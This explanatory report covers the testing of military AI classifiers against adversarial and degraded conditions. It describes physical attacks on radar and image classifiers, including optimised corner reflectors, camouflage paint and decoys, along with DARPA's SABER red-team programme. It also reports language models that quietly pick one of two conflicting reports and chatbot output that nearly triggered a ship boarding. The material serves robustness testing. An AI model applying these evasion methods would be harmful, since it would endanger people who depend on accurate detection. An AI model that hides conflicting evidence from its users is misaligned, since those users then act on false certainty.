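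In simulations, Lemeire and colleagues found that a single reflector fooled the classifier in 99.2% of cases when the attacker knew the exact angle and the test used only the image from that angle. The rate was 47.3% when the true angles could differ from the attacker's estimate by up to 45 degrees. They note that earlier studies of physical attacks on SAR classifiers had implicitly optimised and tested at one angle.

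### Hiding, imitating and looking unfamiliar

Camouflage in the ordinary sense hides an object. Netting breaks up a truck's outline, and insulation reduces its contrast in an infrared image. If this works, the detector misses the truck, producing a false negative. The truck is then missing from every later step, so a scenario classifier may label a convoy of hidden trucks as an empty road.

A decoy imitates an object that is not there and typically causes a false positive for the imitated class. An army can also disguise a real object as something else. A rocket launcher under a civilian truck's canopy causes two errors, a false negative for "launcher" and a false positive for "civilian truck". A decoy can also imitate an object's movement, which affects the decoy's track as well as its label.

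An object can also look unlike anything in the training data. The result is harder to predict, because nothing in training determined how the classifier should treat such an object. The detector may miss it, the classifier may give it a wrong label with high confidence, or the label may still be right. The best response is to abstain from labelling it. If the system also flagged strange objects for a person to inspect, a truck's unfamiliar paint scheme could backfire by drawing attention to it.

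The broadcaster RFE/RL has described images from 2023 of Russian military aircraft with tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising such an aircraft. The tyres may hide the edges of the wings, or they may make the aircraft unlike the training pictures. These explanations call for different tests. If the tyres hide the edges, grey sheets of the same size should work about as well. If the problem is unfamiliarity, adding a few pictures of aircraft with tyres to the training data should largely solve it.

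### Simulated corner reflectors

A corner reflector is three metal plates that meet at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. Radar waves bounce between the plates and return the way they came, so a small reflector can produce a very bright point in a radar image. With support from the US Air Force's research office, Lemeire and colleagues looked for arrangements of reflectors on and around the ten MSTAR vehicles that would make a classifier mislabel them. They assumed that the attacker has a copy of the classifier and knows the radar's specifications, but not its viewing direction.

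The simulation follows a radar along a straight flight path. For each pulse, software adds up the echoes from 15 possible paths through a reflector: three with one bounce, six with two and six with three. The strength of the echo depends on the angle between the reflector and the radar. The software then demodulates and focuses the simulated echoes as a real SAR system would. It adds the resulting image of the reflectors alone to a measured image of the vehicle. The vehicles are slightly off-centre in many images, so the researchers estimated each vehicle's outline to keep the reflectors in the same place relative to it from every direction.

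One reflector gives a strong echo over about a quarter of a circle, so four that face different ways can cover every compass direction. The researchers searched for a separate arrangement for each of the ten vehicles, using images about 10 degrees apart, and tested it on the images in between. Their main target was AConvNet, a network designed for SAR that was 99.6% accurate without reflectors. The fooling rate is the share of images a classifier labels correctly without reflectors but mislabels with them, averaged over the vehicles.

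| Reflectors | Fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Three, optimised | 40.7 |
| Four, optimised | 69.1 |
| Eight, optimised | 82.2 |
| Four, optimised on images 90 degrees apart | 37.0 |
| Four, placed at random | 7.4 |

The random arrangements also covered every compass direction, so extra bright points did little harm by themselves. Most of the effect came from tailoring their positions and orientations to the classifier. An unusual-looking object therefore may not fool a classifier, although this result concerns one kind of change to radar images and may not apply to paint.

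The 69.1% fooling rate depends heavily on the search. The researchers compared four search methods with equal numbers of trials, which gave fooling rates between 35% and 64% before they tuned the best one. A tester who had tried only the weakest method would have thought the classifier much more robust, and a better method than theirs might fool it more often. However, they chose the settings that gave the highest fooling rate, apparently on the same images used for the final result, so the figure may slightly overstate how well this search performs.

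The study aimed to cover a continuous range of angles, but the MSTAR images cover compass directions much better than elevation angles. Seven of the ten vehicles appear only from 15 and 17 degrees above the horizon. An average over directions also doesn't show how often the reflectors would fool the classifier on both of two passes. If errors on the two passes were independent, this would happen only about 48% of the time. They are probably not independent, and the actual rate would depend on the angle between the two directions.

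An attacker without a copy of the classifier could use a substitute classifier to optimise the reflector arrangement. Arrangements computed for AConvNet fooled AlexNet, a general image classifier, 76.9% of the time. Most other substitutes worked less well, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest network to fool.

These results have not been confirmed with a real radar, and Lemeire and colleagues report that nobody has published a validated flight test of such an attack on a SAR classifier. Their model leaves out waves that bounce between a reflector and the vehicle's hull. It also does not account for the vehicle blocking the radar's view of a reflector, which may overstate how many directions the reflectors cover. Because MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, the researchers assumed a reflector's peak brightness to be half the average peak brightness of the vehicles. If real reflectors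 were fainter relative to the vehicle, the attack would probably be weaker.

Placing the reflectors also presents practical problems. The simulation assumes that every reflector is exactly in place, and the computed positions may obstruct moving parts or the crew's sensors. If the vehicle moves, someone has to realign the reflectors.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military vehicles in occupied Ukraine painted with bold zebra stripes. RFE/RL reports that they emerged as Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front. Later pictures showed a truck with a swirling black-and-white pattern. The photographs do not show whether the paint made any drone miss.

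The explanation comes from outside experts. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the patterns would "certainly" affect a detector if its database did not include them. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint makes vehicles look unlike the images a classifier was trained on. Both statements are plausible, but neither expert described testing the software in question, and De Cubber's conclusion depends on what is in that software's training data.

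RFE/RL gives no detection or hit rates for striped and plain trucks. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, said that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and the Ukrainians keep adapting, but declined to give specifics. An army would adapt to camouflage that worked but might also adapt as a precaution, so his answer doesn't show how well the camouflage works, or whether it works at all.

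It is also unclear how much these attacks depend on a classifier. The campaign uses the American-made Hornet drone, among others. An operator reportedly selects an object that AI may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack. Some experts suggest the Hornet can find and strike targets by itself, but Brave1's spokesperson said a human always authorises a strike. Humphreys thinks a person can easily see through the disguise. If an operator watches the video, stripes might only make the software flag a truck later. If the operator looks only at flagged objects, a truck the software misses may get away.

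Humphreys expects each paint scheme to work only briefly, because the defenders can retrain the classifier and the painters can then change the pattern. He estimates that retraining would take thousands of images. Fewer photographs might be enough, since the Dutch experiments with military vehicles got good results from eight real photographs per vehicle combined with 3D renderings, and software can easily render stripes. Nobody has published a test of this approach on these paint schemes.

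Making the detector less selective would be a riskier remedy. Civilian and military vehicles share the roads under attack, and De Cubber warns that a detector trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses. A detector that accepts trucks of any colour may find more striped military trucks but may also flag more civilian ones.

### Decoys and automated classifiers

Russia has used decoys on a large scale in its air attacks. According to an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones carry a lens that strongly reflects radar waves, which makes them resemble armed Shahed drones on radar. The article relays media reports that about half of the drones in some attacks were decoys. If a classifier labelled every drone in such an attack "armed", its recall would be 100% but its precision only about 50%. Each decoy costs less than $10,000,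 while a Western interceptor missile can cost from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

These figures concern the economics of air defence. They do not show that the decoys fool an automated classifier, because a human crew that sees two similar radar echoes may also fire at both.

The article also proposes that armies use decoys to deceive the whole automated chain from sensor to decision. Its author discloses that he founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. While serving in Ukraine, he saw Russian soldiers react to a fake radio call, but he describes the effect on classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". He also points out that outsiders cannot observe the output of an enemy's classifiers.

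He expects a new decoy to work for a short time at best, until the enemy has trained its system on confirmed examples. Retraining helps only if some sensor records a difference between the decoy and the real thing. If two drones have the same radar echo, more examples of that echo cannot help the classifier tell them apart, but data from a camera or microphone might. Even a decoy that the classifier rejects could use up processing capacity or an analyst's time, although he calls this a hypothesis too.

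### Paired trials with real objects

To measure the effect of paint or reflectors, a tester can compare an altered object with an unaltered control. For example, they can park two trucks of the same model near each other, paint one, and fly the same drone past both in the same light. They then swap the trucks and repeat the flight, because one spot may have a darker background. In a simulation, the control can be exact. Lemeire and colleagues used the same measured image with and without reflectors, so only the reflectors could have changed the label.

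Suppose the tester makes 100 paired observations, with the following results.

| | Striped truck labelled correctly | Striped truck labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain truck labelled correctly | 60 | 25 |
| Plain truck labelled wrongly | 5 | 10 |

The classifier correctly labels 85% of the plain trucks and 65% of the striped ones, so the stripes lower accuracy by 20 percentage points. The fooling rate from the reflector study would be 25/85, or 29%. That rate leaves out the five cases in which the classifier correctly labelled only the striped truck.

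In the field, a fooling rate can be above zero even if the alteration does nothing, because a shadow or a slightly different angle can change the label a classifier gives to identical plain trucks. Suppose a classifier is shown 100 pairs of plain trucks. If it labels the first truck correctly in 85 pairs, and in 10 of those 85 it labels the second incorrectly, the apparent fooling rate is about 12%. A tester can measure this effect by including pairs in which both trucks are plain.

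Paint may also have an effect unrelated to its pattern. Fresh paint can be shinier than old paint, and black areas warm up more in the sun, which may show in an infrared image. A third truck, with the same amount of black and white paint in large plain areas, would help separate the effect of the stripes from the effect of the paint. The random arrangements in the reflector study had a similar purpose.

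The tester knows that the striped object is a truck, but also needs to find out whether the images still contain enough information to recognise it. Trained observers can help by labelling plain and striped views from the same sensor, in random order and without seeing the classifier's answer. Each observer should see only one version of a given view, since the plain picture could reveal what the striped one shows.

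If observers recognise 95% of the plain trucks and 93% of the striped ones, most of the classifier's 20-point loss comes from a weakness that people do not share. If the observers also lose 20 points, the stripes have probably removed useful information, and a different classifier may do little better on the same images. The defenders miss the truck in either case, so a test report should include the classifier's error rate as well as the comparison with people. With radar images, the observers need to be experienced analysts, and even they may disagree about unaltered vehicles.

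A convincing decoy should fool human observers, so the tester has to record its correct label, "decoy", before the trial. If both the observers and the classifier call an inflatable tank a tank, the remedy may be another sensor rather than a more robust model.

### SABER and tests in the field

DARPA created SABER to attack military systems in realistic conditions. The programme lasts 24 months and includes two nine-month exercises, with week-long experiments in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. In one exercise, an autonomous ground vehicle must cross terrain to reach a goal while the attackers try to slow it down. In the other, a small helicopter-type drone flies missions such as reconnaissance or strike while the attackers try to make it fail. The ground vehicle will probably have cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and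 radar. The drone will probably have only visible-light and thermal cameras.

The attackers are a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. They may combine physical objects, adversarial methods, computer intrusion and electronic warfare, but they have to work through the AI, so breaking into the vehicle to turn its steering directly would not count. They start without passwords or a copy of the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will vary the red team's access from full knowledge of the model to almost none. The red team also has to consider several sensors at once, because a patch that fools a camera may achieve little if lidar still detects the obstacle.

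The two systems pose different problems for a physical attack. In slides that share the programme's title, its manager, Nathaniel Bastian (2025), says the ground vehicle follows predictable paths, whereas the drone can approach from any direction. A patch beside a track may therefore need to work only from a narrow range of angles, while one meant for the drone has to work from almost any angle. Bastian argues that methods tested on two such different systems should also apply to new ones, but two systems are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

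DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness by

$$\mathrm{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}.$$

Here $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack, so the formula requires an unattacked control. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. The target is a 40% improvement over the starting value by the end of each exercise.

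A higher score does not necessarily mean a more harmful attack. Suppose the weights are equal and the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed under attack, with $T = 0.6$ and $C = 0.4$. The score is then 1.67. If the team reduced $T$ to 0.29 and $C$ to 0.19, the score would rise by about 40% without the vehicle being any slower. Readers will therefore need to see $P$ separately. Because $P$ measures only speed or mission success, it misses the many errors a classifier can make that affect neither.

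DARPA has awarded at least three contracts, worth about $12.6 million in total. BidPulsar, a procurement database, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin in February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems. Kitware (2026), which also develops NRTK, announced a $4 million contract in May to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests.

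DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but HigherGov, another procurement database, lists 1 February 2026 as the start of BAE's contract. If the 24 months began then, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and two of its four experiments should have taken place by October 2026. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, contains no results and still describes adversarial attacks as not "practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA must approve any publication, and much of the work is classified, so the lack of public results does not indicate whether the attacks worked.

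## Tracks, sensor fusion and text reports at the scenario level

Camouflage and altered pixels cause software to miss or mislabel an object. But a scenario label can be wrong even when the software has found and correctly labelled every object, because the meaning of a situation also depends on the order and timing of events, how objects move relative to one another, and facts that no sensor records.

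Suppose a radar measures a quadcopter at 400, 300, 200 and then 100 m from a building. The drone is approaching and may be about to strike, but if the same measurements came in reverse order, it would be leaving. A classifier that computes a score $g(x_t)$ for each position $x_t$ separately and adds up the scores gets the same sum $\sum_t g(x_t)$ for both flights, so it gives them the same label. Similarly, software that keeps the positions but drops the timestamps can't distinguish a drone that circles a building for ten seconds, which may only be turning round, from one that circles for ten minutes, which is probably watching the building.

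The drone's movement relative to the building matters as well. Chen and colleagues, who made the AeroIntent benchmark, compute how fast a drone is moving away from the guarded point:

$$v_{\text{rad}} = \frac{(p-a)\cdot v}{|p-a|}.$$

Here $p$ is the drone's horizontal position, $v$ its velocity and $a$ the guarded point. A drone 100 m east of a building that flies west at 10 metres per second has a value of −10, which means it is closing in. If a navigation error places the building 100 m north of the drone instead, the value is zero, and the drone seems to be flying past. This error is about 140 m, less than the 180 m a jammed navigation system could drift in ten minutes.

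Some facts are missing from the sensor data. A delivery drone with a permit and a drone taking photographs for an attack can fly the same path. A classifier without access to the permits cannot tell them apart, however good its sensors are.

### Inputs that test a sequence

A tester can leave every object label correct and change only the sequence, or the reports about it.

| Test input | What the tester changes | Possible error |
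|---|---|---|
| Dropped segment | Removes a continuous stretch of a track | A probe without its turn looks like a strike |
| Swapped identities | Exchanges two tracks where the drones cross | A strike looks like a transit that changed course |
| Delayed report | Delivers one sensor's data late or out of order | An approach looks like a retreat |
| Feint | Uses a flight that begins like a different intent | The label changes too late |
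| Contradiction | Makes one source disagree with another | The system picks one source and ignores the other |

A dropped segment or a delay doesn't change the correct label, although the remaining data may no longer be enough to determine it. Identity swaps require more record-keeping. Suppose one drone flies past a building while another flies at it, and the tracker swaps them where their paths cross. One track now begins as a transit and ends at the building, while the other begins as an attack and veers off, much like a probe. The correct object label for both is still "quadcopter", but to score the scenario labels, the tester has to know which physical drone produced each detection.

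For a feint, the tester has to record the drone's real purpose before the flight, because the path is meant to suggest a different one. The drone also has to be able to fly the path and still achieve that purpose. Otherwise, a strike drone that never goes near its target could count as having fooled the classifier. In some feints, one drone makes a mock attack to draw attention from another. A classifier that labels each track separately may label both correctly and still miss the feint.

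### The AeroIntent results

AeroIntent tests part of this with simulated drones. Chen and colleagues wrote 22 trajectory programs, each flying a drone in a way that suits one of the five intents. They ran every program in a park, a mountain landscape and a city with 15 versions of the drone, giving 22 × 3 × 15 = 990 sequences. The versions combine three airframes with five payloads: nothing, a box, a bomb, a gun or a missile. Every program flies with every payload, so a missile is as common in a transit program as in a strike program, and recognising the object gives no clue to the intent.

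The researchers made three splits of the data, each holding out one whole program per intent for testing. Each split had 225 test sequences, 45 for each of the five intents, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The paper's own model, AeroMIR, adapts a small vision-language model, which accepts text and images. Its input is 30 radar measurements written out as numbers, a summary of the drone's behaviour computed from them, one camera image and definitions of the intents. The model scores each of the five labels and returns the highest-scoring one. The table compares it with several alternatives, giving averages over the three splits and the standard deviation between splits.

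| Method | Sensor data | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AeroMIR | Radar and image | 71.56 ± 5.16 | 69.84 ± 6.35 |
| Attention-TCN-BiGRU | Radar | 67.85 ± 5.10 | 62.05 ± 5.95 |
| GRU | Radar | 60.00 ± 4.04 | 55.42 ± 3.06 |
| Conventional fusion | Radar and image | 58.22 ± 10.08 | 50.52 ± 10.87 |
| Language model without training on the task | Radar, image and true payload | 20.15 ± 1.11 | 13.64 ± 0.77 |

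AeroMIR is 3.7 points more accurate than the strongest track-only model, a lead smaller than the variation between splits. The lead may well be real, since both models used the same splits, but three splits are too few to be confident. It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from the camera, because AeroMIR received timestamps and gap information that the track-only models did not. The untrained language model that AeroMIR builds on did no better than guessing, even though it received the true payload.

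Both leading models recognised few probes. Across the three splits, the track-only model recognised 3% (4 of 135) and AeroMIR 24% (33 of 135). Probes account for more than half of AeroMIR's errors. A probe may be hard to recognise because its defining feature is that the drone stops short of an attack. A lack of training examples is probably not the whole explanation, because the classifiers trained on only one probe program and one escape program in each split, yet, judging by the overall figures, both models recognised about 73% of escapes.

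AeroMIR's higher average also involves a trade-off between mission types. Compared with the track-only model, it raised recall from 89% to 94% for strikes and from 76% to 94% for transits, but lowered it from 99% to 72% for reconnaissance. A unit mainly concerned about reconnaissance might prefer the track-only model despite its lower average.

On one of the splits, Chen and colleagues trained versions of AeroMIR with different inputs. Macro-F1 was 65% with radar alone, 39% with the image alone and 68% with both. Adding the behaviour summary raised it to 76%. Software computes this summary from the radar data, so the gain comes from presenting the same measurements in a more useful form.

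### Gaps in the track and early labels

To simulate the gaps that a hill or a weak echo might cause, the researchers removed one continuous stretch from a random position in each radar track. With 40% of the track missing, AeroMIR's macro-F1 fell from 69.8% to 59.5%, and that of the strongest track-only model fell from 62.1% to 53.2%. AeroMIR's lead shrank from 7.8 to 6.3 points.

AeroMIR lost slightly more points than the model without a camera, which is somewhat surprising because the gaps did not affect the camera and AeroMIR tends to pick an image from the middle of a gap. One still image may be a poor substitute for several seconds of movement. Rain or smoke that affected both sensors would be a harder test, as would an opponent who chose when the gap occurred.

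In another test, the classifiers received only the beginning of each radar track. The table shows macro-F1 in per cent.

| Share of radar measurements | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AeroMIR | 44.4 | 58.5 | 67.0 | 69.8 |
| Strongest track-only model | 47.3 | 52.8 | 57.1 | 62.1 |

AeroMIR did better with three quarters of the measurements than the track-only model did with all of them, and slightly worse with one quarter. Some early errors are unavoidable because a strike and a probe can begin identically. These are fractions of the measurements, not of the elapsed time, so they do not show how long the defenders would have left to react.

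AeroIntent leaves out most of the other inputs in the list. The simulator identifies which radar echoes come from the drone, so the tracks contain no false echoes or swapped identities. All sensors share one clock, and the system knows the position of the guarded point in advance. No program deliberately imitates another intent. The 45 test sequences for each intent in a split come from a single program, so they are variations on one flight pattern, not independent trials. A new style of strike could therefore produce a very different score.

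### Rules for hostile intent

Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, tested a system that makes a new decision every second. India's Aeronautical Development Agency funded the work. The researchers simulated 500 flights of 20 seconds for each of eight target types, including a fighter, a bomber, an airliner and a missile. Three classifiers estimated the type from data such as speed, altitude, turn rate and radar reflection. They were 74% to 81% accurate separately and 88% accurate combined.

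A decision tree then labels the target "hostile", "non-hostile" or "suspicious" based on its estimated type and three movement rules: whether the target is getting closer, whether it points at the observing aircraft, and whether it does so from behind. This step was 93% accurate.

Bhutia and colleagues used the same rules to decide which parts of a flight count as an attack, so the 93% score mainly measures how well the software reproduces their definition. It does not measure whether the software can infer a pilot's purpose. The definitions also overlap, since an attacking military helicopter qualifies as both hostile and suspicious.

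The score for target type has a similar complication. The system may answer "bomber or airliner" when it cannot tell the two apart, and at least in the scores for whole flights, that answer counts as correct for either. This is a reasonable way to abstain, but it puts the target in the middle threat level. A bomber that the system cannot tell from an airliner therefore meets the definition of "non-hostile" as long as it is not attacking.

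The researchers also added noise to the test data. With $x$ for a feature that they had rescaled to a common range, the noisy values were

$$x + n \quad \text{(additive)}, \qquad x(1+n) \quad \text{(multiplicative)},$$

where $n$ is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| $\sigma$ | Type, additive | Intent, additive | Type, multiplicative | Intent, multiplicative |
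|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5 | 93.2 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| 0.1 | 87.2 | 92.7 | 87.4 | 92.6 |
| 0.2 | 86.8 | 89.9 | 87.4 | 90.6 |
| 0.3 | 85.9 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 88.4 |
| 0.4 | 83.9 | 83.4 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 0.5 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 86.6 | 84.8 |
| 0.6 | 77.8 | 77.6 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| 0.7 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 83.4 | 83.0 |

Intent classification loses accuracy at lower noise levels than type classification. At an additive noise level of 0.3, accuracy falls by 1.6 points for type and 5.9 points for intent. One plausible reason is that each rule has a yes-or-no answer, so a small error can turn "getting closer" into "moving away". Multiplicative noise reduces accuracy less, perhaps because it hardly changes values near zero.

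Bhutia and colleagues regard the lower noise levels as realistic but do not tie them to the errors of any particular sensor. The noise is also independent for each feature, so a target's speed can be wrong while its acceleration remains correct. None of these tests removes part of a track or delays a report. The researchers say their method assumes a single target and does not model cooperative or deceptive behaviour, which they describe as common in real combat.

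### How fusion can produce false certainty

Bhutia and colleagues combine the classifiers using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for merging uncertain evidence. Each source divides a total belief of 1 among individual labels and sets of labels, such as "bomber or airliner". Belief assigned to the set of all labels means "unknown".

Dempster's rule multiplies the beliefs of two sources. If $m_1(B)$ is the first source's belief in $B$ and $m_2(C)$ the second source's belief in $C$, their product supports whatever $B$ and $C$ have in common. Where they have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict $K$ and rescales the rest so that it adds up to 1:

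$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B\cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C), \qquad K = \sum_{B\cap C=\emptyset} m_1(B)\,m_2(C).$$

Suppose a radar classifier gives "strike" 0.99 and "transit" 0.01, while a camera classifier gives "reconnaissance" 0.99 and "transit" 0.01. There are four products.

| | Camera: reconnaissance (0.99) | Camera: transit (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: strike (0.99) | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
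| Radar: transit (0.01) | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, transit |

The conflict is 0.9999. Only the 0.0001 for "transit" remains, and dividing it by $1-0.9999$ gives 1. The fused label is "transit" with complete certainty, although both sources gave it a very low score. The defenders would see no sign that the sensor reports had conflicted.

Dempster's rule can be defended here. The radar classifier gave "reconnaissance" a belief of zero and the camera classifier gave "strike" a belief of zero, so if both are completely reliable, "transit" is the only remaining possibility. The mistake is to assume complete reliability. If 1% of each classifier's belief is reserved for "unknown", the rule gives about 0.49 for strike, 0.49 for reconnaissance and 0.015 for transit. Bhutia and colleagues reserve a share equal to each classifier's error rate, so their system should avoid the extreme case. Software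 that multiplies two sets of probabilities and rescales them also produces this false certainty.

More evidence does not necessarily correct the error. If a third source gives "strike" 0.99 and "transit" 0.01, two of the three sources strongly favour a strike, but Dempster's rule still returns "transit" with certainty because the camera's zero has permanently ruled out "strike".

Yager's rule assigns the conflict to "unknown" instead of discarding it. For the radar and the camera, it gives 0.0001 for transit and 0.9999 for unknown. This shows the disagreement, but Bhutia and colleagues object that it is little help in making a decision. Their alternative assigns conflict to sets that they define in advance. If one set were "strike or reconnaissance", it would receive most of the belief in the example, and a commander would at least learn that the drone is probably not just passing through.

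Another weakness of Yager's rule is that the result depends on the order in which the system combines reports, which matters when some arrive late. If the system combines the radar with the camera and then adds the third source, which favours a strike, the result is 0.99 for "strike". If the camera's report arrives last, the system first combines the two sources that favour a strike, and the result is 0.98 for "unknown". A tester can look for this fault by feeding the same reports to the system in different orders.

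Fusion over time can also produce too much certainty. Suppose each second of data gives 0.8 to "non-hostile" and 0.2 to "hostile". After ten seconds, the odds under Dempster's rule are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, for "non-hostile". If the target then attacks, it takes ten seconds of equally strong evidence for "hostile" just to bring the two labels back to even. In the aircraft study, combining evidence this way reduced intent accuracy from 93% to 85%.

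Bhutia and colleagues solved this by discarding earlier evidence whenever new evidence differs too much from it. Accuracy returned to 93%, which is no better than using each second of data separately. The fused system was more confident, which is useful only if the extra confidence is justified. The reset may also create a weakness, since one second of badly corrupted data could make the system discard correct earlier evidence.

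### When another sensor helps

If a radar and a camera each miss 10% of drones and their errors are independent, both miss the same drone 1% of the time. Now suppose rainstorms blind both sensors 5% of the time, and each independently misses about 5.3% of drones otherwise. Each sensor still misses 10% overall, but both miss the same drone about 5.3% of the time. The shared fault removes roughly half the reduction in missed drones that adding the camera would otherwise provide.

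Sensors that work on different physical principles can still share faults. A radar and a camera may depend on the same clock, position data or network. Their classifiers may have trained on data from one simulator and learnt the same shortcut. In AeroMIR, radar gaps help determine which camera image the model receives, so a radar fault can change the visual evidence too. That dependence seems minor, since other ways of choosing the image lowered macro-F1 by less than 2 points.

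Whether an added sensor helps against an attacker depends on how the system combines the results. If it raises an alarm when either of two sensors detects a strike, an attacker has to fool both to hide a strike but only one to cause a false alarm, so the added sensor gives the attacker another way to cause one. If the system requires both sensors to agree, the reverse is true. With three sensors and a majority vote, an attacker has to fool two for either purpose, unless one action affects several of them, as jamming satellite navigation might if all three rely on it.

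An extra sensor can also make the classifier worse without any attack. In AeroIntent, conventional fusion of radar and camera scored lower on average than the simpler GRU model with radar alone. The fusion model's score varied widely between splits, so the difference may be chance, but it is a reason to test the fused system rather than assume it is at least as good as its best sensor. A thorough test would degrade each sensor separately, then both together through a common cause, and finally let an attacker change everything the threat model permits.

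### Language models that read reports

Language models can combine written reports much as fusion software combines tracks. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine language models handle missing and contradictory information. The models ranged from large commercial ones to small ones that run on a laptop. They received 136 scenarios drawn from armed conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed, and had to recommend a course of action. Recommending an action goes further than labelling a scenario, but a model that misunderstands the situation is unlikely to recommend the right action.

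The benchmark scores each recommendation from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. To simulate missing information, the researchers removed 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences in a scenario. To simulate contradictory information, they replaced the same shares of its tactical data points with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. Every model received the same altered scenarios.

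Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, scored highest. Its score was 0.84 with complete information, 0.82 with 20% of the sentences missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. Contradictions lowered its score more than missing sentences did, to 0.48 when 40% of the data points were in conflict. Under the same condition, the score of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, fell from an already low 0.17 to 0.06.

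According to Li, Wang and colleagues, the models rarely became more cautious or asked for clarification. When information about terrain and civilians was missing but troop numbers remained, the models often just compared the numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other. Dempster's rule fails differently, but in both cases the person who receives the answer can't see that there was a disagreement.

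The two conditions are not directly comparable, because 40% of the sentences and 40% of the data points may contain different amounts of information. Replacing a data point also removes the original, so the contradictory scenarios combine false information with missing information. Part of the decline is probably unavoidable, because even an expert cannot target an enemy position that the scenario no longer mentions. The study did not give the degraded scenarios to human planners for comparison. The scoring categories also award no points for recognising that information is missing, so a sensible request for more reconnaissance could get a low score.

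The scoring also relies on language models. Three of the nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored their own and the other models' answers against checklists written by military law experts. In a check on 27 scenarios, models using these checklists agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time. That check covered whether a recommendation was legal, which is easier to verify than whether it was well timed.

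### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, an article about attacks on military data, mentions a case in which the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship. It attributes the mistake to an AI system that led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

The primary source is a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). It describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response.

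The details come from four anonymous sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises CNN's account, an analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air. Officials discovered the error when they examined the report more closely shortly before the planned operation.

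Homeland Security News Wire's version adds that the ship was going "to Iran," but CNN did not report a destination, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire also uses the case to illustrate the danger of corrupted data, but the published accounts describe a chatbot's mistake and no hostile manipulation. The case is therefore closer to a fusion failure than to an adversarial attack.

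CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Without the original intelligence, it is impossible to tell whether the chatbot invented the nuclear connection or misread an ambiguous document. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and there were no joint guidelines for catching them. That suggests a wider problem but does not show how often it occurs.

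If the account is right, the error concerned the ship's cargo, so a test of object recognition would not have found it. The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Recipients treated the result as ordinary intelligence, probably because it had the standard format and did not show that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. A tester could reproduce this step by giving the software documents in which the cargo is uncertain and counting how many of the finished reports still describe it as uncertain.

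## Choosing test conditions and counting enough trials

A tester can add gaps, glare, decoys or contradictory reports to almost any recording, so they have to choose which of these to test, how strong to make them and how many trials to run. A sensible plan starts with the intended use, the unacceptable errors and a threat model. Before running any trials, the tester picks factors and severity levels, checks that the labels still hold, measures a baseline, and fixes the number of trials and the pass rule. The tester repeats the trials whenever the model changes. Someone who chooses the conditions or the pass mark after seeing results can easily, even unintentionally, end up with a test that the classifier happens to pass.

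### Intended use and unacceptable errors

Suppose a truck with a radar and a camera guards a field headquarters, and a scenario classifier labels each approaching drone with one of the five intents. The operator needs the label by the time the drone is 300 m away. If the radar detects a drone at 1,500 m and the drone flies at 20 m/s, the classifier has 60 seconds to label it.

The intended use determines which errors are unacceptable. Confusing "reconnaissance" with "probe" may do little harm if the operator responds to both in the same way. It is much worse if the classifier still gives a strike another label at 300 m, or labels a delivery drone "strike". Overall accuracy doesn't show how often either of these errors occurs, so the tester needs the recall for strikes at 300 m and the share of transits labelled "strike".

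The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to help make requirements testable. A requirement such as "works reliably in bad weather" is too vague to test, but "labels at least 80% of strikes correctly by 300 m with ten seconds of radar data missing" is specific enough.

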